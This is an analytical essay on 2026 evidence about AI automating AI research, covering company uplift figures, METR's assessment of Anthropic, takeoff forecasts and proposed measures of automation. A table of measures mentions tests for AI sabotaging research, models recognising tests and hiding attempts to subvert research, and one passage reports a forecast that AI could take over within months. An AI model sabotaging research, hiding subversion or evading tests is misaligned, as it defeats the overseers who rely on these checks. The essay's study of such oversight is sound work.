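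Google's recent progress also bears on whether AI gives the leading companies a decisive advantage in research. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 points on its Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-6 Astra (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class scored 30. Tadepalli had assumed that better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, and does not see how Google could have caught up if those models were so important to research.

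This is reasonable evidence against a runaway lead. Google gained 23 points on the index while finding no significant speed-up from AI, so a company can make a large, visible gain without one. But much of Google's progress could have come from computing power, as its own explanation for Argon's score suggests. The tie was also with OpenAI, not Anthropic, and the survey points to only a modest uplift at OpenAI. Tadepalli accepts that Google's internal models are probably still behind. If a rival has a much better unreleased model, a tie between public models is weak evidence about who is ahead.

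### Benchmark horizons and real work

Naam compares both companies' internal data with the time horizons that forecasters use. For the benchmark figures, Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into a time horizon on METR's tasks. All the comparisons are at an 80% success rate.

| Time horizon being compared | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
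|---|---|---|
| Converted from the ECI scores of the matching models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from the best ECI score on 1 September, 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes from the rough fit above. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or the benchmark trend, so it is falling further behind both. Naam concludes that AI is much less capable of real research than the influential forecasts assume.

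In an addendum, Naam takes up three objections, one of which is that the ECI may not be the right index for the comparison. This seems correct for the largest ratios. METR's own November figure is 27 hours at 50% success, which corresponds to about six hours at 80%. Naam's conversion gives 26.7 hours at 80%, for a date almost three months earlier. With six hours instead, the ratios in the last row fall to about 30 and 40, near those in the first row. A gap of that size still needs explaining, so the objection weakens the headline figures more than the argument.

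Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would be a lead of about 18 months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI in November, which makes such a long lead very unlikely. Anthropic might still be better at using its models. Naam complains that the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody outside the company can check.

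The remaining objection, about impossible tasks, is more serious. METR chooses tasks that people can do, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that cannot be fixed or to find an effect that does not exist. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, no agent could exceed 80% success, even on the shortest tasks. The true share is unknown, but its effect on the 80% time horizon can be estimated from OpenAI's October success rates, and it is large. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, the horizon on the others would be about 33 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be about 77 minutes, and METR's six hours would be only about five times as long.

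The comparison is more robust at 50% success, where METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours estimated for OpenAI. Most of that gap might come from a difference in how people are timed. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If that ratio applies here, a task that takes an outsider 27 hours would take an insider between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, the two time horizons could describe models of similar ability.

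Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of 27 hours does not mean AI can do 27 hours of a researcher's work. Anyone who read it that way should expect automation later. But forecasters such as Greenblatt already require a much longer time horizon for automating engineering than for any ordinary task, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones. Multiplying their requirement by 33 or 177 would count the same difference twice. The slow growth of the internal 80% horizon is a better argument for later dates. If AI becomes able to do longer tasks but does not become much more reliable at short ones, people will have to keep checking its work, and the benchmark trend will overstate how soon a company could do without them.

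### Whether the companies' reports conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the companies' measuring different things.

| Company | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rise in capability scores, compared with an earlier period | 1.9 times as fast, according to METR |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development work that Claude leads | 26% in August, under 1% in February |
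| OpenAI | Tasks of four to eight hours that agents finish without help | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| OpenAI | What staff would trade for the best agents | 40% of headcount or 30% of compute |
| Google DeepMind | Rise in capability scores | Steady |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that need a person to steer or contribute | About 88% |

The three companies' measures of automation are compatible. In Anthropic's index, as described by The Rundown AI, Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a broad instruction under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Google could still count a task that Claude leads as a change that needed a person, and OpenAI could count it as one with an intervention.

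Anthropic's 26% also suggests a smaller uplift than its staff reported. If the work Claude led had taken people no time, they would have finished everything 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To reach the twelvefold uplift in the October polls, AI would also have to make people about nine times as fast at the remaining 74%. A ninefold gain on work that people still lead is hard to believe, even though Claude's share may have grown between August and October and AI surely helps with tasks it does not lead.

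The measures of pace are harder to reconcile. Anthropic's capability scores rose almost twice as fast as before, while the rise in Google's did not speed up. Both can be accurate, because the companies started from different positions and their computing power grew at different times. But their coding agents were broadly similar in ability, so if AI alone had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, Google should have sped up somewhat too. The simplest explanation is that AI has contributed less to Anthropic's acceleration than METR's guess of 80%, and that compute, hiring or a slow earlier period contributed more. Anthropic may instead have found a much better way to use AI in research, and the redacted evidence might show this.

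Mowshowitz disagrees and says METR's conclusion is consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic have been saying. OpenAI's statements match that conclusion on the direction of the change but not on its size. OpenAI wrote in September that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", which could describe a gain of 10% or 100%. It added that the overall pace would probably not increase as much as its figures for code and experiments. In November it maintained that "humans are still central to AI development", according to the headline of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

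OpenAI's task data do not suggest that coding will be fully automated in 2027 unless progress speeds up considerably. Suppose, leniently, that AI could replace the company's programmers once it completed half of their month-long tasks without help. The time horizon on internal work would then have to double a little over six times from 2.2 hours in October. That would take until spring 2029 at five months per doubling, or until about September 2028 at METR's faster rate of 3.6 months.

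## From faster research to takeoff: the forecast of November 2026

OpenAI's records suggest that AI will not fully automate coding before 2028 or 2029 unless progress speeds up. The AI Futures Project now expects progress to speed up. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues replaced forecasts that were less than three months old. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029, and nobody else in the group expected one sooner. In November, all of them thought one would probably arrive during 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which could do all white-collar work, would exist before 2028.

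They wrote the post in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions. METR's report influenced them more than anything else. But inferring a 2027 takeoff from that report requires further assumptions about what caused Anthropic's speed-up, whether it will lead to further speed-ups, and whether AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else.

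### From a doubled pace to 1.7

METR judged that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this figure is to treat the acceleration as one doubling and attribute 80% of that doubling to AI, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Another is to start from the 1.9-fold speedup measured on Anthropic's capability index and attribute 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI, which gives 1.72.

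The result depends much more on the inputs than on the choice of method. METR would not have been surprised by a true pace of 1.3 or 3, which the first method converts to factors of 1.2 and 2.4. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below 50% after accounting for the extra experiment compute Anthropic probably gave its researchers. With a doubled pace and a share of 50%, the factor is 1.4.

The group estimates that a factor of 1.7 puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August version of the group's own model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

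A surprise like that could mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement is too high. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting such a figure if the true factor was at least 1.7, and a 10% chance if it was lower. The likelihood ratio is then 6, which raises the probability that the factor was at least 1.7 from 4% to only 20%. Someone who fully trusted the August model should still have thought the true factor was probably below 1.7. The forecasters had good reason not to trust it fully, since earlier changes to their models had moved their forecast dates by years. But several of their November calculations take 1.7 as given, which gives the earlier expectation no weight.

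### Six methods and their dates

The group used five simple methods and a filtered version of its full model.

| Method | Date for a SAR | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 | Automation brings no further acceleration |
| The labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff judge their own speed accurately |
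| AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 | Automation brings no further acceleration |
| Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) keeps adding more uplift than the one before | July or December 2027 | For July, that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago; for December, that staff reports are accurate |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain an explosion |
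| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The model describes correctly how automation speeds up progress |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its settings. Todd, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's task data in much the same way and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. A person still supervises the tasks that Claude leads, so even leading 100% of them would not make it a SAR.

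Most of the dates fall in 2027, but they have too much in common to count as six separate forecasts. Nearly all the new evidence comes from one company over about one year. If Anthropic's index overstates the acceleration, or its staff overstate their speed, several of the dates move later together. Davidson's model contributes least because it assumes the disputed feedback. If automation keeps speeding up research, the methods that leave out further acceleration would give dates that are too late.

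The February date needs the most caution. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median SAR date in those runs was only three months later, in February. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in a typical run that met the first condition.

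In the median surviving run, AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026. Little that the companies have published supports this, and OpenAI's researchers were still complaining about their agents' judgement in the autumn. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, but unless they are much better, the AI in the surviving runs is more advanced than what the company had.

Filtering also keeps the structure of a model that had just failed. If Anthropic sped up for a reason the model leaves out, such as a late gain from training models to reason, a run could match November's figure by chance and still be wrong about what follows. The authors looked for reasons their model had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

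Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed development. The reasoning is that past data are noisy, and small differences in how fast progress accelerates change the date a lot. According to the same post, Paul Christiano, who had expected the world economy to give several years' warning, now predicts very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

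### Cotra's chain from capabilities to labour

Cotra's estimate that a doubled pace implies a labour uplift of about 10 depends on an assumption at each step.

| Quantity | Speed-up | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities | 2 | METR's estimate is about right, and AI is the cause |
| Algorithms | 2 to 3 | Training compute grows at its old rate and supplies a third to a half of normal progress |
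| Researchers' labour, at the start | 4 to 9 | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute grows at its old rate |
| Researchers' labour, after several months | About 10 | Ideas get harder to find, and hiring does not speed up to compensate |

The result is very sensitive to the third step. In Redwood Research's post on the fourfold figure for Mythos, Greenblatt gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so doubling progress requires an uplift of 5.3, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. He also considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and the required uplift would be 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7 and 21 with 0.3.

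Greenblatt understood the AI Futures Project's model to require an uplift of about 8 to double progress. Anthropic estimated in the spring that doubling progress would take about ten times the uplift it was then observing, or roughly 40 if the fourfold figure is taken literally. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25 in Greenblatt's formula. The twelvefold uplift that staff reported in October is therefore more than enough to double the pace on Cotra's assumptions, but far too little on the ones Anthropic seemed to be using six months earlier.

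The kind of uplift the staff had in mind also matters. Cotra's factor of 10 means every researcher does everything ten times faster, which is worth much more than having ten times as many people. People could easily report a different quantity that Greenblatt lists, how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. That figure can be very high if the week included a lot of low-value work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

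Cotra's most doubtful assumption seems to be the one about experiment compute, for the reason Tadepalli gives. If Anthropic had let experiment compute grow to twice its old trend, the labour uplift needed in Greenblatt's formula would fall from 5.3 to about 3.

Public figures do not show whether computing power for experiments has grown faster than before. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those totals do not separate experiments from training runs and customer use, and the fourfold annual growth may be a continuation of the old trend.

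In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe in a true fourfold uplift, his median wait for an Automated Coder would fall from four years to about 1.3, and his wait for AI to reach parity with people at AI research would fall from five years to about 2.5. That would put an Automated Coder in the second half of 2027 and parity in the autumn of 2028. So a well-informed forecaster could accept an uplift large enough to speed up progress by 75% and still not expect AI to take over research in 2027. A tenfold uplift by November would presumably have shortened his forecasts further.

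Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with faster research producing better AI that speeds up research again. In that case, an extrapolation that Cotra calls naive gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it holds depends on how much each round of research improves the AI.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Suppose AI does all the research and the company's computing power stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Economists summarise the balance between these two effects as r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

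If r is 1.2, doubling software quality requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before. But the software doing the work is now twice as good, so the work goes twice as fast, and the doubling takes 1.78/2 = 0.89 times as long. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 0.8, the factor is 1.19, and progress slows down. At exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady rate. Acceleration sustains itself only if r is above 1.

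| r | Next doubling, after one that took six months | Doublings in the first year | Doublings in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 1.9 | 4.3 months | 2.5 | No limit in the formula |

The explosion fizzles out at an r of 0.8 and keeps going at an r of 1.2, yet after a year the two cases are only about a quarter of a doubling apart, which is less than two months of progress. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so measurements like these could not distinguish the two cases at that point. The gap would be hard to miss after two years, but that would be too late for an observer who wanted to know in advance.

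Nobody can run the test yet, because people still do part of the research and companies keep adding computing power. Both violate the formula's assumptions, so research could be speeding up today whether r is above or below 1.

Existing estimates of r come from historical data. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite research by Ho and Whitfill that found central values of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

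If the first doubling takes six months, a tenfold pace arrives after about 19 months with an r of 1.9, but after just over four years with an r of 1.2. Reaching it within a year and a half therefore requires an r near the top of the range or a faster first doubling. Chan and colleagues describe the data as limited and the uncertainty as substantial, and 1.2 is near the point where the conclusion reverses.

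Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same kind of condition from a standard economic model of research:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the efficiency of the software, L is research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the work, labour equals computing power times efficiency, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β. When no work is duplicated, r in the earlier formula is 1/β, so an r of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent of 1.17. (Ord calls this exponent r as well, so figures for "r" from different papers can't always be compared.)

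In the equation, A reaches infinity by a definite date if the exponent is above 1. Ord does not think anyone in the field believes this will happen, and points out that the equation leaves out the time it takes to build each AI. An AI has to be built before it can help build the next one, so growth cannot reach infinity unless that time shrinks towards zero. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies can improve a model after its main training run, and more efficient training shortens the wait, but nobody knows how much difference either will make.

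Even if every generation took three months, growth would be faster than exponential for as long as each generation brought a larger proportional improvement than the one before. The limit on generation time mainly counts against forecasts in which years of progress happen within days. It does not rule out a takeoff that lasts a year.

### Whether computing power would hold it back

Davidson, whose toy model is one of the six methods, is less confident than the AI Futures Project about what METR's report implies. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI.

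Davidson revised his view of the first link most. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of capability in one year, and the research labour they supplied seems to have grown much more than he would have expected from a gain of that size. This conclusion depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the speed-up.

METR's evidence bears less on the second link. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled although its training compute did not start growing faster, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without extra compute. But Davidson finds it more plausible that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute could not discover them.

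On the third link, Davidson thinks a given amount of effort may now produce somewhat more progress than it used to. He also argues that if sceptics of METR's attribution are right that AI did not supply much extra labour, something else has to explain why progress sped up. One candidate is that progress has become easier to make, which would itself make an explosion more likely. Sceptics can avoid this conclusion if hiring or experiment compute grew unusually fast, and Tadepalli believes compute did.

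Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects progress to be much faster once AI fully automates AI research.

The second link strongly affects how high r must be, because the formula above assumes that effort rises in proportion to software quality. If Greenblatt's exponent applies instead, doubling the AI labour while experiment compute stays fixed raises effort by a factor of only 2^0.55, or 1.46. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, and acceleration sustains itself only if r is above about 1.8. At an r of 1.2, each doubling would take 22% longer than the one before. Even at 1.9, each would take 98% as long, so progress would hardly accelerate.

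This calculation is rough, and Greenblatt warns that his formula may not hold for very large changes in labour or compute. The calculation also applies the exponent to estimates of r that may already account for some of the effect. Still, it shows that someone could accept every historical estimate of r and doubt that software alone would produce an explosion.

The direct evidence on this question is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-only explosion is impossible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to that of the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and better prediction methods might remove the need for big ones. But small experiments may not reveal what works at the frontier. Davidson co-wrote the paper, so its caution does not independently support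 his own.

Companies will also keep buying chips in 2027, and the added computing power could keep progress accelerating for some time even if software alone could not. But a takeoff that needed new chips would depend on factories and construction, so it would probably be slower than the one the AI Futures Project describes.

### From AI research to all expert work

The forecast for TED-AI needs one more step, from AI research to virtually all expert work. In the AI Futures Model, a SAR takes this step through further AI research, so anything that makes a SAR arrive sooner also makes TED-AI arrive sooner.

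Tadepalli objects that many people who expect superintelligence to take a long time dispute this step. They think AI would need data from other fields, and that an automated researcher could not collect it quickly. METR studied how far AI has automated AI research at one company, and its findings give those people no reason to change their minds about what happens after that research is automated. Tadepalli finds the obstacle plausible but does not claim to have settled the matter.

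He is right about the step, but that doesn't mean a sceptic's forecast should stay where it was. Suppose a sceptic gives TED-AI a 20% chance of arriving before 2028 if a SAR arrives in 2027, and no chance otherwise. If METR's report raises the chance of a SAR in 2027 from 10% to 70%, the chance of TED-AI before 2028 rises from 2% to 14%, even though the sceptic's opinion of the step hasn't changed. That is still well below 35%.

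A forecaster who gives a SAR a 70% chance and TED-AI a 50% chance by the end of the year has to believe that TED-AI would follow by then in about 71% of the cases in which a SAR arrives. That leaves little time, since TED-AI would have to follow within four months if a SAR arrived in September. The group used the simple methods mainly to date a SAR and the filtered model to forecast what would come after it, so the probability for TED-AI probably depends more on that model than the probability for a SAR does.

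It is reasonable to think the step would be short. Mowshowitz expects a company with a SAR to use it to build better AI and so reach TED-AI quickly. Such a system could work on the obstacle itself, for example by finding ways to learn from fewer examples. Chan and colleagues point out that AI has already improved at mathematics and coding by generating its own attempts and learning from which ones succeed. This method needs no new data from people. The gains also extend beyond skill at AI research, since METR measured Anthropic's acceleration on an index that combines many benchmarks.

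It is unclear how widely that method of learning works. An AI researcher can change some code and quickly find out whether the result is better, but in biology feedback may come slowly from expensive experiments. Chan and colleagues also report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and that people may struggle to produce useful examples for an AI more capable than they are.

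Much of what top experts do, such as advising clients and judging which projects to fund, is hard to check, and AI has improved more slowly at this kind of work. A SAR might therefore surpass experts in many fields within months but still take years to surpass them in "virtually all". Surpassing experts in many fields would look like a takeoff to most people, but it would not fulfill the forecast for TED-AI.

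### If companies or governments slow down

Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their SAR forecast. If companies or governments do deliberately slow AI development substantially, nothing that happens in 2027 can test the forecast. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made a stricter assumption, that development would be as fast as technically possible. Almost any delay for safety would have broken that assumption, but the November forecast still applies if delays are small.

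But it is unclear how large a slowdown has to be to count as substantial. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 was deliberate but probably not substantial. A three-month pause by one company while its rivals carried on would be harder to classify, and so would a rule that delayed the use of new models for research without limiting their training. If no SAR existed at the end of 2027, the forecasters could blame such a delay, and critics could say that it made no difference.

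A slowdown is also more likely if AI is advancing quickly, since rapid progress is the main reason to want one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI is on course for a SAR in 2027, and that companies slow down in 30% of the cases where it is on course and 10% of the cases where it is not. A SAR then arrives in only 54% of the cases without a slowdown, because slowdowns have removed a larger share of the fast cases than of the slow ones.

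So "60%, assuming no slowdown" could mean either the chance of a SAR if nobody chose to slow down, which is 60% in this example, or the chance among futures in which nobody does, which is 54%. A scorer at the end of 2027 could check only the second. The difference is modest here, but it grows if alarming evidence makes a slowdown much more likely.

A third figure, the probability that a SAR will actually arrive in 2027, must account for the chance of a slowdown. In this example, this probability would be 42% if any slowdown prevented a SAR that year. Someone could agree with the AI Futures Project about the technology and still expect 2027 to end without a SAR. Mowshowitz likewise notes that the forecast dates would move later if companies or governments acted together to slow or pause AI development.

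A slowdown would also make some of the indirect evidence for judging the forecast harder to interpret. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how much of its research AI leads, and says it would expect the figures to shift if companies coordinated on pacing the frontier, as Amodei has proposed. If the share levelled off after such an agreement, outsiders could not easily tell whether the agreement had worked or AI had reached tasks it could not do.

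## Proposed measures of AI research automation as early evidence

Each company that published figures about its own research in 2026 chose what to measure and how to define it. In March, before most of those figures appeared, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 common measures to track how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. If companies adopted the measures and released the figures, outsiders could check a forecast of takeoff in 2027 against comparable figures from every company, provided the figures changed early enough.

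### The fourteen measures

Most existing data on automation are benchmark scores, which measure what AI can do on a test but not how much of a company's research it does. Anthropic accepts this and says that direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

| Measure | What it captures | Who would collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Companies, outside testers | Real research is messier, and models soon reach the maximum score |
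| Trials of AI alone, people alone and both together | Whether people still add anything | Companies, outside researchers | Expensive, and results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| Tests that instruct an AI to sabotage research | Whether oversight would catch it | Companies | Cannot show whether AI would try this unprompted |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much oversight AI needs | Companies, outside testers | Models may recognise the test |
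| Fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Progress in algorithms | Companies, outside researchers | Does not identify the cause |
| Staff surveys on productivity | How much staff think AI helps | Companies | Subjective |
| Surveys on AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI influences what the company trains and releases | Companies | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Software that logs researchers' time | A shift from doing research to directing AI | Companies | Invades privacy and misses thinking done away from a screen |
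| Defects in AI's work | Whether human review is good enough | Companies | Some defects surface late or never |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How much oversight AI needs | Companies | AI may hide them |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether AI replaces staff or widens the gaps between them | Companies; outsiders in part, from public profiles | Hiring also follows funding and the job market |
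| Division of computing power among activities | A shift towards running AI researchers | Companies; outsiders roughly, from spending | Customer demand and efficiency gains also change it |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Machines replacing labour | Companies | Rises with larger training runs too |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much companies let AI do alone | Companies | Practice may differ from the rules |

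The tests for sabotage and misalignment, the records of defects and the counts of subversion attempts mainly concern oversight and would provide little evidence of when a takeoff will start. Of the other measures, Chan and colleagues describe only the task scores and the trials as leading indicators. Many of the rest record automation that has already happened. Their results may still come early enough to help forecast superintelligence, because evidence that AI had automated coding could arrive well before the end of a year-long takeoff.

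The share of research work that AI does is hardest to interpret as it nears 100%. If AI did half the work in no time and gave no help with the rest, researchers would finish twice as fast. Going from 90% to 95% would also double their speed, from ten times the original to twenty. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last human task could therefore speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures. Anthropic has met a mild version of this problem, with human review becoming the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

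Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. AI can make researchers more valuable until it can replace them, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before full automation. Continued hiring in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against a takeoff.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also points out that the proposals do not specify what value of a measure would signal too much risk. Forecasters have the same problem. If a company reported that AI did 60% of its research, people on both sides of the argument about 2027 could claim that the figure supported them, unless they had agreed beforehand what it would mean.

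### Faster monitoring, with triggers

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues found that forecasters lack real-time insight into what models can do. They argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend an approach closer to that of quantitative finance, in which analysts follow many imperfect indicators at once, update quickly and look for sudden breaks as well as trends. The indicators would include time horizons, scores on privately held benchmarks and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. Because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, testers would add new questions every month or generate them during the test.

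Sarma and colleagues consider the speed-up of research inside AI companies the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They want companies to monitor it in a standard format, but recognize that no company would want to go first, because the figures could help competitors, attract regulators or damage its reputation. An industry agreement or government coordination might solve this.

They also suggest two triggers for reconsidering forecasts that put advanced AI far in the future. One is AI completing several-week software projects on its own. According to Greenblatt, AI had done this by April 2026 for software that is easy to check, but not for most AI research. The other is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. If that doubled researchers' productivity, the overall pace would rise by only about 20–30% in the simple model given earlier. Both triggers are reasonable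 grounds for planners to reconsider their forecasts, but both could occur well before a takeoff.

### Why people misjudge their own uplift

Asking staff how much AI helps them is easy, and companies have relied on it heavily. The best evidence against trusting the answers comes from a randomised trial that METR ran with data from February to June 2025. Fortune reports that 16 experienced software developers took part. They listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers recorded how long each task took.

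Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, points out that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. On average they overestimated its effect on their time by 40 percentage points, so they must have believed it had saved them about a fifth of their time.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, since it was measured in a small group using the tools of early 2025. The developers' mistake is more relevant today. METR knows of no other study that compared survey answers with measured results for the same people and the same quantity.

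A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (METR, 2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. Bowley criticises posts that presented the 18% as a finding, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speed-up had grown.

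The trial failed largely because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. METR thinks the results understate the true gain from AI, because the developers who refused and the tasks held back were probably the ones AI helped most.

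*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for this. The overall speed-up in the trial was about 6%, and assumptions that deliberately favour AI raise it to about 20%. The correction still relies on guesses about people and tasks that METR never observed. Such trials also get harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants cannot choose.

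METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Part of the gap probably comes from low-value work that people would not have done without AI, such as building an interactive dashboard of little use to the project.

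Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That estimate is much closer to what the developers in the first trial believed than to what METR measured. Those developers thought they had saved a fifth of their time, which would make them about 1.25 times as fast, but they worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. The comparison is only weak evidence because the two groups did different work and answered different questions.

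The largest reported gains look the least reliable. METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Both findings are reasons to doubt the twelvefold average in Anthropic's October polls, though Anthropic's staff were using much stronger models.

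The earlier surveys that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were weaker still, with fewer than 20 respondents each. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommends surveying more people, asking about value instead of speed, and questioning managers, who may judge the gains more objectively than the people using the tools.

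The share of code that AI writes has a similar flaw, though it looks more objective. At Anthropic it rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. According to a guess in a post on Redwood Research's blog, even at 90% engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

### What AI researchers would find telling

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked what would change their minds. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

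Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. That proportion is not a reliable estimate for the whole field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the interviewers found some of them by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement.

Participants disagreed mainly over whether the path to automated research is already clear. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often thought breakthroughs would be needed. Participants' explanations for this split gave reasons both to trust and to doubt the company researchers' view. These researchers have watched sceptical predictions fail at first hand, but believers are also more likely to join those companies, which have investors to impress. Fifteen participants distinguished coming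 up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. OpenAI researchers' remarks a year later about their agents' judgement are consistent with that expectation.

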